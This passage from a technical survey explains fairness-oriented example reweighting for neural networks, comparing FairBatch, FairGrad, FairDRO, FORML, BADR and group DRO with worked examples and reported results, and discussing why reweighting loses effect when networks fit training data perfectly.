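Unlike a multiplier method, the genetic search of Saini and colleagues doesn't require a constraint whose violation has a sign. It scores each candidate set of weights by ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the training data and testing on the remaining tenth, ten times over. Sets that no other set beats on both performance and fairness are the most likely to become parents. A new set usually takes each weight from one of two parents at random, and each weight then has a 10% chance of a random change. The search produces a collection of sets with different trade-offs between performance and fairness, from which someone has to choose.

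Saini and colleagues repeated their comparison using the area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy. This area measures how well the scores rank positive examples above negative ones. With this measure, the searched weights beat both fixed and equal weights on 7 datasets for demographic parity and on 5 for false negative rates, compared with 10 and 2 with accuracy. Using a statistical model, Saini and colleagues confirmed that the size of the benefit depended on the fairness measure but did not clearly depend on the performance measure.

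They suspect that demographic parity is easier to improve partly because it can be improved in bad ways. They give a toy example in which a model approves neither of the two people in one group and three of the four in another. After reweighting, it still approves nobody in the first group but only one person in the second. The gap in approval rates falls from 0.75 to 0.25 and accuracy stays at 4 out of 6. One of the two people who lost their approval had a positive label. A search that scores models only on accuracy and the gap will rate this levelling down as an improvement.

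The search also trains thousands of models for a single dataset, which is tolerable for random forests and rarely so for large networks.

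## Changing the weights during a single training run

Retraining a large network every time the weights change often takes too much compute. A single-run scheme instead changes the weights during training, either after every epoch (one pass through the training data) or after every batch (the small set of examples used for one gradient step). Disparity is then measured while the network is still learning, so it may fall because of the new weights or because of the additional training, and one measurement is not enough to tell which.

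### FairBatch: drawing one group more often

FairBatch, the method of Roh and colleagues, reweights examples by changing how often each kind enters a batch. For equal opportunity, it adjusts one number, $\lambda$, the probability that the next example drawn is a positive member of group B. The total probability of drawing a positive stays at its usual value, so raising $\lambda$ makes positive members of group A less likely to be drawn. The sampling rates for negatives do not change.

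In the dataset of 1,000 people, the shares start at 0.10 for B's positives, 0.30 for A's positives and 0.60 for the negatives. After each epoch, the procedure compares the average loss on the two groups' positives and moves $\lambda$ by the step size $\alpha$ toward the group with the higher loss. If that group is B and $\alpha=0.01$, the shares of the positives become 0.11 and 0.29. A positive member of B then counts 1.10 times as much as before, and a positive member of A 0.97 times as much. After ten epochs in the same direction, both shares are 0.20 and the weights are 2.0 and 0.67.

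FairBatch changes $\lambda$ by the same amount whether the disparity is large or small, so $\lambda$ moves back and forth around its target. Jiang and Nachum's multipliers, by contrast, change less as the violation shrinks. Roh and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by cross-validation from values between 0.0001 and 0.05.

FairBatch's theory describes the gap in terms of error rates, but its published algorithm compares average training losses, which can rank the groups differently. Suppose group A has ten positives, six with a score of 0.9 and four with 0.45, and group B has nine with 0.9 and one with 0.001. At a threshold of 0.5, the true positive rates are 0.6 in A and 0.9 in B. The average losses are 0.38 in A and 0.79 in B, where one confident mistake accounts for most of the loss. FairBatch would therefore draw B's positives more often, although A has the lower true positive rate.

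Equalized odds requires another share, which divides the negatives between the groups. After each epoch, FairBatch adjusts only the share with the larger loss gap. Updating both exactly would require the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is far too large to compute for a neural network. Roh and colleagues argue that changing the positives' share affects the gap among positives directly and the gap among negatives only weakly, so adjusting only the share with the larger gap works almost as well.

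For demographic parity, FairBatch aims for a condition stricter than parity. When all four combinations of group and label are equally common, it tries to make the error rate on positives equal the error rate on negatives within each group. If these rates are equal, the classifier predicts the positive label for exactly half of each group. This satisfies parity, but so would any other rate shared by both groups. When the combinations are not equally common, FairBatch uses a rescaled version of the condition.

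With more than two groups, the implementation compares only adjacent groups in a list. If each of five groups differs from the next by 0.02, the first and last could therefore differ by 0.08.

### FairBatch on tables and on faces

With logistic regression, FairBatch removed most of the disparity on all three datasets Roh and colleagues used. Each cell gives the value without weights, followed by the value with FairBatch.

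| Dataset | Equal-opportunity disparity | Accuracy | Demographic-parity disparity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | .115 → .012 | .885 → .855 | .257 → .040 | .885 → .794 |
| COMPAS | .239 → .022 | .681 → .681 | .192 → .036 | .681 → .681 |
| AdultCensus | .054 → .011 | .845 → .844 | .125 → .010 | .845 → .823 |

On COMPAS, FairBatch removed 91% of the equal-opportunity disparity without reducing accuracy. On AdultCensus, where fixed reweighing had made that disparity worse, FairBatch did as well as Jiang and Nachum's retraining scheme, which needed many more epochs. Accuracy fell sharply on the synthetic data, so the COMPAS results do not carry over to every dataset.

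The gains on neural networks were smaller. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned two image classifiers, ResNet18 and GoogLeNet, on UTKFace, a set of 23,708 face photographs, with race as the group. When the networks predicted one of four age bands, FairBatch reduced the equalized-odds disparity by about 30%, from .311 to .220 for ResNet18 and from .294 to .202 for GoogLeNet. When they predicted gender, accuracy with FairBatch was .894 for ResNet18 and .891 for GoogLeNet, compared with .893 and .888 without it. Discarding images until all groups were equally large reduced the age disparity more than FairBatch did, to .139 and .168, but it lowered accuracy in the gender task to about .60.

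For convex losses, Roh and colleagues prove that the gap first shrinks and then grows as $\lambda$ increases, so moving $\lambda$ in the direction that shrinks the gap leads to its single minimum. The proof assumes that training finishes for each value of $\lambda$, but the algorithm changes $\lambda$ after one epoch. They offer no guarantee for non-convex models, which include nearly all neural networks.

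### FairGrad: a weight derived from the Lagrangian

Maheshwari and Perrot (2022), in *FairGrad*, start from the same kind of constrained problem as Agarwal and colleagues but look for a single model instead of a randomized classifier. They divide the data into groups $k$, which for equal opportunity and equalized odds are combinations of demographic group and label. For each one they define $F_k$, which is positive if the current model treats the group better than the reference population and negative if it treats the group worse. With one multiplier per group, the objective is

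$$L=\text{err}+\sum_k\lambda_k F_k$$

The overall error is a sum of group error rates, $\text{err}=\sum_k P(k)\,\text{err}_k$. Each of the usual fairness definitions also makes $F_k$ a sum of group error rates, $F_k=C_k^0+\sum_j C_k^j\,\text{err}_j$, with constants $C$ that depend on the definition and the group sizes. Substituting both and collecting the terms that contain $\text{err}_k$ gives

$$L=\sum_k\Big[P(k)+\sum_j C_j^k\lambda_j\Big]\text{err}_k+\text{a part that does not depend on the model}$$

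The bracketed term is the weight on group $k$'s average loss. Without multipliers, this weight is the group's share of the data, as in ordinary training. The multipliers follow the gradient of $L$, so each one changes by $\eta F_k$, where $\eta$ is 0.01 by default.

For equal opportunity, the weight on the positives of group $a$ is $P(a,1)+P(a\mid 1)(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)-\lambda_a$. Suppose again that the model correctly classifies 240 of A's 300 positives and 60 of B's 100. The error rate is 0.20 on A's positives, 0.40 on B's and 0.25 on all positives, so $F_A=0.05$ and $F_B=-0.15$. After one update the multipliers are 0.0005 and −0.0015. The weight on A's positives falls from 0.30 to 0.29875, and the weight on B's rises from 0.10 to 0.10125.

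FairGrad updates the weights with every batch. It computes each $F_k$ from the network's predictions on the batch, updates the multipliers and weights, and then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. It uses error rates only to compute $F_k$. For the gradient, Maheshwari and Perrot replace them with cross-entropy, because an error rate does not change smoothly with the parameters.

If the gap in the example stayed the same, the weight on A's positives would reach zero after 240 batches. FairBatch has to stop there because a probability cannot be negative, but FairGrad keeps lowering the weight below zero.

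### Why some fair models require negative weights

When a group has a negative weight, the total loss falls as the network makes more errors on that group. This has the same effect as the flipped labels in the method of Agarwal and colleagues. Maheshwari and Perrot prove that reweighting cannot produce some fair models without negative weights.

Their proof concerns accuracy parity, which requires the same error rate in every group. Under this definition, the group weights sum to 1 whatever the multipliers are. Suppose one available model has error rates of 0.10 in group A and 0.20 in group B, and the most accurate model with equal rates (the fair model) has 0.25 in both. The fair model's weighted error is 0.25 under any weights. If the weights are non-negative, the unequal model's weighted error is at most 0.20, so training that minimizes weighted error will never choose the fair model.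 With a weight of −1 on A and 2 on B, the unequal model's weighted error is $-0.10+0.40=0.30$, which is higher than the fair model's.

In general, if weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the multipliers can at most put all the weight on the worst-off group, so a model's value in the game between model and multipliers is its worst group error rate. An unfair model therefore beats every fair model whenever its worst group error rate is lower than the error rate of the most accurate fair model. If weights can be negative, moving more and more weight from the best-off group to the worst-off group raises an unfair model's value without limit, so only fair models have a finite value.

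The fair model in this example is worse for both groups. Negative weights make exact parity reachable exactly when it requires this kind of sacrifice, and Maheshwari and Perrot note the connection with levelling down. One response is to allow some deviation from parity. Their version of the method that does this keeps separate multipliers for too much advantage and too much disadvantage, and both stay at zero while the deviation is small. With linear models on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the average deviation stayed at or below the set tolerance, and accuracy rose as the tolerance grew.

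Negative weights also carry a numerical risk. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a network can lower its weighted loss indefinitely by becoming more confidently wrong about a group with a negative weight. This stops only if the multipliers reverse once the group has lost its advantage. FairGrad users should log the weights and watch for a group whose loss keeps growing.

### FairGrad with neural networks

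Maheshwari and Perrot compared several methods on the Adult census data, using a network with three hidden layers. They report the average absolute value of $F_k$ over all combinations of group and label, which the table below lists as "level". All values are averages over five random splits.

| Weights | Equalized odds: accuracy | Level | Equal opportunity: accuracy | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
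| None | .8299 | .0448 | .8382 | .0242 |
| Fixed, from group sizes | .8285 | .0102 | .8293 | .0051 |
| FairBatch | .8379 | .0200 | .8415 | .0082 |
| FairGrad | .8270 | .0118 | .8373 | .0053 |

These levels are smaller than the gaps between groups, partly because the average for equal opportunity counts negative examples as zero. Without weights, the worst-off group's true positive rate was .082 below the overall rate and the best-off group's was .015 above it, a gap of about .10. FairGrad reduced that gap to about .02.

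Fixed weights computed only from the size of each demographic group did as well as FairGrad in both comparisons, so the benefit of changing weights during training is doubtful in this setting. But the fixed weights barely changed equalized odds with a linear model (.0440, against .0453 without weights) or accuracy parity with the network (.0564, against .0575). FairGrad reduced the network's accuracy-parity level to .0034, while accuracy fell from .8438 to .8054. Across all their datasets, Maheshwari and Perrot found no method consistently best at both accuracy and fairness.

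They also fine-tuned ResNet18 on UTKFace with race as the group. For predictions of gender, FairGrad cut the demographic-parity level by three quarters, from .0448 to .0111, and accuracy fell from .869 to .840. For predictions of age, it cut the equalized-odds level by two fifths, from .0843 to .0506, and accuracy fell from .687 to .649.

### Small batches give noisy measurements

A batch may contain very few members of a group, and FairGrad computes the disparity from that batch alone. Suppose a batch of 32 from the example data has ten positive members of A, eight of whom the network finds, and only two positive members of B. If the network finds 60% of B's positives in general, the batch can give three results:

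| Found in B | Probability | Estimated true positive rate | $F_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | .36 | 1.0 | +.17 |
| 1 of 2 | .48 | 0.5 | −.25 |
| 0 of 2 | .16 | 0.0 | −.67 |

The average of $F_B$ is −.17, which correctly indicates that B is at a disadvantage. But the standard deviation, .29, is larger than the average in magnitude, and in more than a third of these batches $F_B$ is positive, which lowers the weight on B's positives.

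A small step size limits the effect of the noise because the multiplier adds up many measurements. With $\eta=0.01$, one hundred such batches move B's multiplier by −.17 on average, with a standard deviation of .03, so the direction is almost certain. The noise matters more near the end of training, when the true gap is close to zero and random errors alone move the multiplier. It also matters more for rare groups, because a combination of group and label that makes up 1% of the data is missing from 72% of batches of 32.

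Maheshwari and Perrot tried batch sizes from 8 to 2,048 with linear models on CelebA. FairGrad produced a fair model at every size, and results varied slightly less between runs with larger batches. They recommend large batches where possible. The groups in this test were men and women, both common in the data, so the test provides little evidence about rare groups.

A procedure can also measure less often and on more data, as FairBatch does after each epoch. For a model that recognizes emotions in speech, *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) describes a multiplier that depends on the gap on a separate development set. At each evaluation, the multiplier changes by $\eta$ times the difference between the gap and the tolerance, and it stays between zero and a fixed maximum. The multiplier scales a fairness penalty in the loss, but the same update could set example weights.

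### FairDRO: the worst weighting for each label

Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, obtain the weights from a robust objective, one that guards against the worst case in a set of possibilities. For each label $y$, their method, FairDRO, finds the group weights $q_a^y$ that make the weighted loss as large as possible, and it trains the network to reduce that largest value:

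$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal Y|}\sum_{y}\ \max_{q^y}\ \sum_a q_a^y\,L_a^y(\theta)$$

Here $L_a^y$ is the average loss on members of group $a$ with label $y$, and $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of labels. The weights for each label must sum to 1 and may be negative. A radius $\rho$ limits how far they can move from equal weights.

For each label, the inner maximum equals the average of the group losses plus $\sqrt{\rho\,\text{Var}}$, where Var is the variance of those losses across groups. Choosing the worst weights is therefore equivalent to adding a penalty on differences between groups. If the losses are error rates, the penalty is zero only when all groups have the same accuracy for that label. With two labels, meeting this condition for both is equalized odds. Treating the labels separately matters because a single set of weights for all combinations of group and label would also penalize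 differences between labels, which equalized odds permits.

The weights that reach the maximum are

$$q_a^y=\frac{1}{m}+\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{m}}\;\frac{L_a^y-\bar L^y}{\sqrt{\sum_b (L_b^y-\bar L^y)^2}}$$

for $m$ groups with average loss $\bar L^y$. With $\rho=1$ and error rates of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 in three groups, the weights are −0.07, 0.33 and 0.74. The best-off group already has a negative weight.

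With two groups, the formula reduces to $\tfrac12\pm\tfrac12\sqrt\rho$, so the weights depend on which group has the higher loss but not on the size of the difference. They switch abruptly when the other group's loss becomes higher, which can make training unstable. FairDRO therefore moves only part of the way to the new weights after each epoch. The fraction, $1-t/T$ at epoch $t$ of $T$, shrinks steadily from 1. This smoothing reduced the gap from 5.76 to 1.99 percentage points on Adult, but only from 5.50 to 5.20 on COMPAS.

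FairDRO computes the weights from error rates on the whole training set and trains the network with cross-entropy. It also fills each batch with equal numbers of examples from every combination of group and label. On CelebA, the largest combination has 67,054 images and the smallest has 1,567, so ordinary batches would contain few examples from the smallest.

### FairDRO's results, with and without negative weights

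Jung and colleagues measure the largest accuracy gap between groups for each label and average these gaps over the labels. They compute accuracy by weighting every combination of group and label equally. For each method, they report the setting with the smallest gap among those that kept at least 95% of the ordinary model's accuracy.

The best image result came from ResNet18 on CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the groups were men and women. The gap fell from 14.24 to 2.57 points, and accuracy rose from 85.80% to 87.95%. On UTKFace, with three age classes and four ethnic groups, the gap fell only from 19.42 to 14.25 points, and accuracy rose from 78.83% to 79.48%.

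FairBatch also reduced the gap in both image tasks, to 10.62 points on CelebA and 15.92 on UTKFace. But it increased the gap from 12.24 to 18.91 points when Jung and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize toxic comments, grouped by the ethnicity mentioned in each comment. On the same task, fixed reweighing lowered the gap to 7.78 points and FairDRO lowered it to 7.07. Results varied by about four points across four random seeds, so chance probably does not explain the increase. FairBatch changes its weights in fixed steps, and they may not have had time to settle in only three epochs of fine-tuning, but the experiment did not test this.

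Jung and colleagues also ran FairDRO with the weights restricted to non-negative values, which directly tests what negative weights contribute. The first three columns of numbers give the gap in percentage points, and the last three give the accuracy in the worst-off group.

| Data and model | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, non-negative | Gap, negative allowed | Worst accuracy, ordinary training | Worst, non-negative | Worst, negative allowed |
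|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 6.83 | 5.76 | 1.99 | 76.86 | 77.38 | 75.60 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 14.51 | 6.42 | 5.20 | 50.78 | 53.91 | 53.91 |
| UTKFace, ResNet18 | 19.42 | 13.75 | 14.25 | 61.00 | 66.50 | 65.75 |
| Toxic comments, BERT | 12.24 | 7.89 | 7.07 | 61.26 | 67.24 | 62.85 |

Negative weights reduced the gap on three of the four datasets but never raised the worst-off group's accuracy. On Adult, they removed most of the remaining gap but left the worst-off group with lower accuracy than ordinary training did. With BERT, they narrowed the gap by less than one point and lowered the worst-off group's accuracy by more than four. For the two neural networks, non-negative weights therefore look like the better starting point, and if negative weights are used, each group's accuracy needs to be checked.

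### Learning the weights by differentiating through training

The update rules so far use one weight per group or combination. Yan, Seto and Apostoloff (2022), in *FORML*, learn a separate weight for every training example, using a small held-out set on which they measure fairness. Each batch involves four steps:

1. Take a trial gradient step on the training batch with the current weights.
2. Compute a fairness loss for the resulting network on examples from the held-out set.
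3. Differentiate that loss with respect to the example weights, through the trial step, and update the weights.
4. Return to the parameters from before the trial step and take the real step with the new weights.

Ignoring the normalization of the weights, the derivative in the third step equals $-\eta$ times the inner product of the gradient of the fairness loss on the held-out set and the gradient of the example's loss. The example's weight rises when the two gradients point in similar directions, because a step on the example then also reduces the fairness loss, and falls when they point in opposite directions. A softmax, which converts any set of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1, keeps the weights positive.

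Only the held-out set needs group labels, which helps when they are scarce, but the improvements were small. Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to predict which CelebA faces annotators had called attractive, with gender as the group. The gap in true positive rates fell from 24.91 to 22.32 percentage points with almost no change in accuracy, while Jiang and Nachum's weights left it at 24.63. The standard errors for the drop to 22.32 were about 1.7 points each, so five runs are too few to show that the difference is real. The evidence is somewhat better for the worst-group false negative rate, which fell from 36.51% to 31.14%.

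On CIFAR-10, a set of small images of animals and vehicles, Yan and colleagues treated each image class as a group. The gap between classes fell from 8.79 to 7.97 points across 30 runs, with standard errors below 0.2. This difference is reliable but involves no demographic groups. They also used the learned weights to choose training data, removing the 10% of CIFAR-100 images with the lowest weighted loss. An ordinary network trained on the rest had a gap of 43.8 points between classes, compared with 46.0 for the full dataset and 46.8 after random removal.

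Learned weights need not depend on group membership. *LiLAW* (2025) adapts weights to the difficulty of each example without using group labels, and this generally improved five fairness measures for a three-layer network on the Adult dataset. Such a method has no term that enforces fairness, so improvement on one dataset does not guarantee improvement on another.

Yan and colleagues differentiate through a single gradient step, which may be a poor guide to the weights' effect on a finished model. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, estimate the effect on the fully trained model instead. Their method, BADR, solves a bilevel problem, in which one optimization contains another:

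$$\min_{\lambda}\ \text{Fair}(w_\lambda)\quad\text{where } w_\lambda \text{ minimizes } \sum_a\lambda_a F_a(w)$$

Here, $w$ stands for the model's parameters, $F_a$ is the average loss of group $a$, Fair is any smooth measure of unfairness, and the group weights $\lambda_a$ are non-negative and sum to 1.

BADR still needs only one training run because it simultaneously takes a gradient step on the model, improves a helper vector $v$, and adjusts the weights. At the solution, $v=-H^{-1}\nabla\text{Fair}$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted loss. The inner product of $v$ with a group's loss gradient then gives the change in unfairness per unit of extra weight on that group, after the model has fully adapted. The algorithm approaches this $v$ gradually, without inverting $H$.

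Tanji and colleagues restrict the weights in this way because they want a Pareto efficient model, one in which no group's loss can fall without another's rising. Under mild conditions, a model that minimizes a non-negative combination of group losses has this property. Weights that depend on the label as well as the group don't guarantee it, and neither do fairness penalties. In their tests on US employment records, logistic regression with a growing fairness penalty produced models whose losses could have been lower for both men and women.

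BADR and FairGrad differ on what to do when exact parity and efficiency conflict. In the earlier example, FairGrad uses negative weights to reach the model with an error rate of 0.25 in both groups. BADR excludes models that are worse for everyone, even if the disparity then remains. BADR's weights are also less precise for equal opportunity, because more weight on group B raises the influence of its 300 negatives as well as its 100 positives.

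On test data, BADR did better on the chosen fairness measure than other Pareto-efficient methods and was no less accurate. The experiments used linear models (logistic regression, support vector machines and ridge regression) on tabular data. The convergence proofs require a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum and curves upward in every direction. Neural networks do not satisfy this condition, so the proofs do not cover them, and BADR has not been tested on them.

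### The five schemes compared

No scheme has a full guarantee for neural networks, so the choice of scheme depends mainly on the fairness definition, the size of the smallest group and whether negative weights are acceptable.

| Scheme | What it measures | When weights change | Definitions | Negative weights | Theory for non-convex networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBatch | Average training loss by group and label | After each epoch | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds | No | None |
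| FairGrad | Error rates in the current batch | After each batch | The same three, and accuracy parity | Yes | None, and a fair solution may not exist |
| FairDRO | Error rates on the training set | After each epoch, or every 100 batches for BERT | Equal accuracy across groups for each label, which is equalized odds with two labels | Yes | Partial: without smoothing, parameters approach a stationary point under regularity conditions, with no guarantee for the weights |
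| FORML | Fairness loss on held-out examples | At each batch | Any with a differentiable loss; tested on true positive rates | No | None |
| BADR | A smooth fairness measure | At each gradient step | Any with a smooth approximation | No | None; the proofs require strong convexity |

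## Keeping the weights effective when a network fits its training data perfectly

Example weights matter only when a model has to trade one error against another. A large network can often classify every training example correctly. When it does, the weights may have no lasting effect, and the disparity the procedure measures on the training data is no longer informative.

### How the two failures arise

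If a network can bring every example's loss close to zero at once, the weighted and unweighted losses have the same minimum for any positive weights. Flipping labels or using negative weights changes the minimum, because it changes which predictions lower the loss.

For equal opportunity, the procedure stops too early. In the dataset of 1,000 people, a network that fits perfectly correctly classifies all 300 positives in group A and all 100 in group B. Both true positive rates are 1, so the violation is zero and the multipliers stop changing. On new applicants, the rates may still be 0.80 and 0.60.

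For demographic parity, the procedure never stops, because predictions that reproduce the labels have a positive rate of 0.25 in group B and 0.40 overall, which is a violation of −0.15 in every round. Under Jiang and Nachum's update with $\eta=1$, B's multiplier grows by 0.15 per round and reaches 15 after 100 rounds. Each positive in B then weighs $e^{15}$ (about 3.3 million) times as much as each negative, and B's 300 negatives have a combined weight below 0.0001. With a limited number of training steps, a network will at some point stop fitting these negatives, and B's positive rate may jump from 0.25 to nearly 1 from one round to the next.

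Demographic parity on these training data is incompatible with a close fit. The way to equalize the rates with the fewest errors is to approve 100 of B's negatives, which makes 100 errors in 1,000 predictions. So no network with a training accuracy above 90% can satisfy parity here, under any weights.

The single-run schemes fail in different ways. FairGrad's multipliers stop changing when training error reaches zero, because their updates depend on error rates. FairDRO's formula divides by the spread of the groups' error rates, which is then also zero. FairBatch compares the groups' losses, which are tiny but rarely equal, so it keeps taking fixed-size steps. In the method of Agarwal and colleagues, the budget caps the multipliers, but a network that fits all its training data will also fit any flipped labels.

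### Why the effect of weights fades

An example with two points shows how this happens during training. Put a positive example at $x=1$ and a negative one at $x=-1$. Let the model's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a positive label) be $a(x-b)$, where $b$ is the decision boundary and $a$ is the steepness. For a confident correct prediction, cross-entropy is roughly $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the log-odds in favor of the correct label. If the positive example has weight $w$ and the negative one has weight 1, the loss is about

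$$w\,e^{-a(1-b)}+e^{-a(1+b)}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b=-\ln w/(2a)$. A weight of 256 moves the boundary to −0.28 when $a=10$, but only to −0.028 when $a=100$. Training keeps increasing $a$ because a steeper model has a lower loss on both points, so the boundary drifts back to the midpoint.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed this drift in realistic networks. They trained a convolutional network for 1,000 epochs to distinguish 5,000 cat images from 5,000 dog images, separately with each of 17 class weightings from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. By the end, that number was indistinguishable from the unweighted network's, and without regularization all the networks had test accuracies between 80% and 85%.

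The networks also agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, as did 78% of networks with the same weighting but different random seeds. Each weighting's label was a majority vote over nine seeds, which tends to raise the first figure. Still, changing the weights by a factor of tens of thousands seems to have affected the labels no more than changing the seed.

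The effect of the weights faded slowly, starting well after training accuracy had reached 100%. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases, the more extreme weightings took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. A short fine-tuning run may therefore end while the weights still matter. The experiments used fixed class weights, so they do not directly test weights that respond to group disparity.

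Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a formal account of Byrd and Lipton's observation in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result theoretically, under strong assumptions, to any procedure that repeatedly reweights examples during training. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average loss.

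The argument is simplest for a linear model with more features than examples and a squared loss. Each gradient step moves the parameters by a weighted sum of the examples' feature vectors. The example weights change the size of each term, but the total movement is still a weighted sum of the same vectors. If the vectors are linearly independent, only one point reachable this way fits every label, so any weighting that brings the training error to zero reaches the same solution as unweighted training.

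Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks with a squared loss. For cross-entropy without regularization, their proof covers only linear models. These converge to the boundary with the largest margin, which is the midpoint in the two-point example. Zhai and colleagues assume that training continues indefinitely and that the weights converge to positive values. In a single-run scheme, a multiplier that keeps growing violates the second assumption. A retraining scheme keeps the weights constant within each round, so the assumption holds however extreme they are, but the required training time may be impractical.

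### Fair on the training data, unfair on new data

A perfect fit to the training data also hides disparity between groups. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues trained a large image network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. They added fairness penalties to the loss instead of reweighting examples, but the penalties rely on the same training measurements as reweighting does. The table gives the difference between men and women in the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the five conditions.

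| Training | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | .002 | .007 | .047 |
| Equal-loss penalty | .003 | .005 | .028 |
| Equalized-odds penalty | .002 | .007 | .087 |
| Demographic-parity penalty | .004 | .011 | .076 |

The training gap was almost zero before any penalty was applied, so the penalties had little to correct. Two of the three models had larger test gaps than the ordinary one, but the test set contained only 234 images, so chance may explain much of the increase. On the roughly 45,000 validation images, the penalties made little difference in either direction. The evidence that they failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did harm. The equal-loss penalty did reduce the test gap between the sexes, but it widened the gaps between age groups for the condition where it helped most.

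Other work also finds that fairness can be worse on test data than on training data. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-10 networks on CelebA and found that the difference between training and test data was more than ten times as large for equalized odds as for classification error. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) reports this problem on COMPAS for several methods that enforce fairness during training, especially with few training examples. Small networks can also have this problem. In *Generalization communities*, a worked code example from notebook.community, a network with ten hidden units predicts high crime rates. Without constraints, the most that any group's false positive rate exceeds the overall rate is .088 on the training data and .179 on the test data.

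### Early stopping and weight decay

Example weights keep their effect in the two-point example if something limits the steepness $a$. Early stopping does this by ending training sooner. An L2 penalty, also called weight decay, does it by adding the squared size of the network's parameters to the loss, which penalizes steep models. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty restored some of the effect of example weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and does not penalize large parameters, did not. Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network, preserved some of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain why.

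*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) tested both remedies with weights that change during training. Its method, group DRO, repeatedly multiplies each group's weight by an exponential of that group's current loss, so the groups with the highest losses gain influence. When all training losses are near zero, these factors are near 1 and the weights barely change.

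They fine-tuned ResNet50 on CelebA and on Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 bird photographs in which most water birds appear against water and only 56 against land. They also fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Each group combined a label with a misleading attribute, such as the background or whether a negation was present. Each cell gives test accuracy in the worst group, first for ordinary training and then for group DRO.

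| Data | Standard settings | Strong L2 penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0%, 76.9% | 21.3%, 84.6% | 6.7%, 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1%, 41.1% | 37.8%, 86.7% | 25.0%, 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7%, 66.4% | not reported | 66.0%, 77.7% |

CelebA is the clearest example. At standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO, which changes the group weights during training, both fitted the training data almost perfectly and had the same worst-group accuracy. When both were stopped early, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 63 percentage points higher. This improvement required both the changing weights and early stopping, since early stopping lowered worst-group accuracy under ordinary training. Early stopping also reduced group DRO's average accuracy from 94.7% to 91.8%.

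On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points even though the network fitted every training example, so weights can still affect a network that trains for a finite time. A stronger L2 penalty did not help BERT, so early stopping is the safer first choice for fine-tuning a language model.

The penalties that worked were much larger than usual. Sagawa and colleagues raised the coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 0.1 for CelebA and to 1.0 for Waterbirds. Zhai and colleagues explain why a mild penalty is not enough. If a reweighted network with a squared loss still reaches a training loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of an ordinary network by at most the order of $\sqrt\epsilon$, so the penalty has to worsen the training fit noticeably. In their demonstration on six images of digits, the reweighted and ordinary models were identical with a coefficient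 of 0.1 but differed with a coefficient of 10.

Even with regularization, some groups can overfit more than others. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, test accuracy was 15.4 points lower than training accuracy in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group with $n_g$ examples before updating the weights, which gives small groups extra weight even when their training loss is low. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only about one point.

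They also compared group DRO with fixed weights that gave every group equal influence, tuning the regularization for both. Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (91.4% against 88.0%), CelebA (88.9% against 83.3%) and MultiNLI (77.7% against 64.8%). Changing the weights during training can therefore improve on fixed weights when the network can't fit all its training data perfectly. However, higher worst-group accuracy does not guarantee a small disparity between groups.

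*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) makes the case for early stopping by analyzing the training dynamics of a simplified model. But Zhai and colleagues cite benchmarks of realistic applications in which reweighting methods did not significantly outperform ordinary training, even with early stopping.

A third way to prevent a perfect fit is to train fewer parameters. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes applying fairness training only to the last layer. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies which loss weights are best when only that layer is retrained and has too few parameters to fit every example. This step should use data the network has not seen. If the full network has already fitted its training set, its last layer can separate those examples perfectly, and the same problem returns.

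Discarding examples also works where weighting fails, because a network cannot fit examples it never receives. Byrd and Lipton found that removing part of one class changed a network's predictions, and that weights intended to cancel the resulting imbalance failed to do so. However, discarding data greatly reduced accuracy in the UTKFace gender task.

### Measuring violations on held-out data

If training predictions are too good to reveal disparity, the procedure can measure it on examples that the network does not train on. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, start from the game between model and multipliers and give the two players different data:

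1. Split the training data into two parts.
2. Update the network on the first part, using the current multipliers.
3. Measure each constraint violation on the second part and update the multipliers.
4. Repeat the second and third steps.

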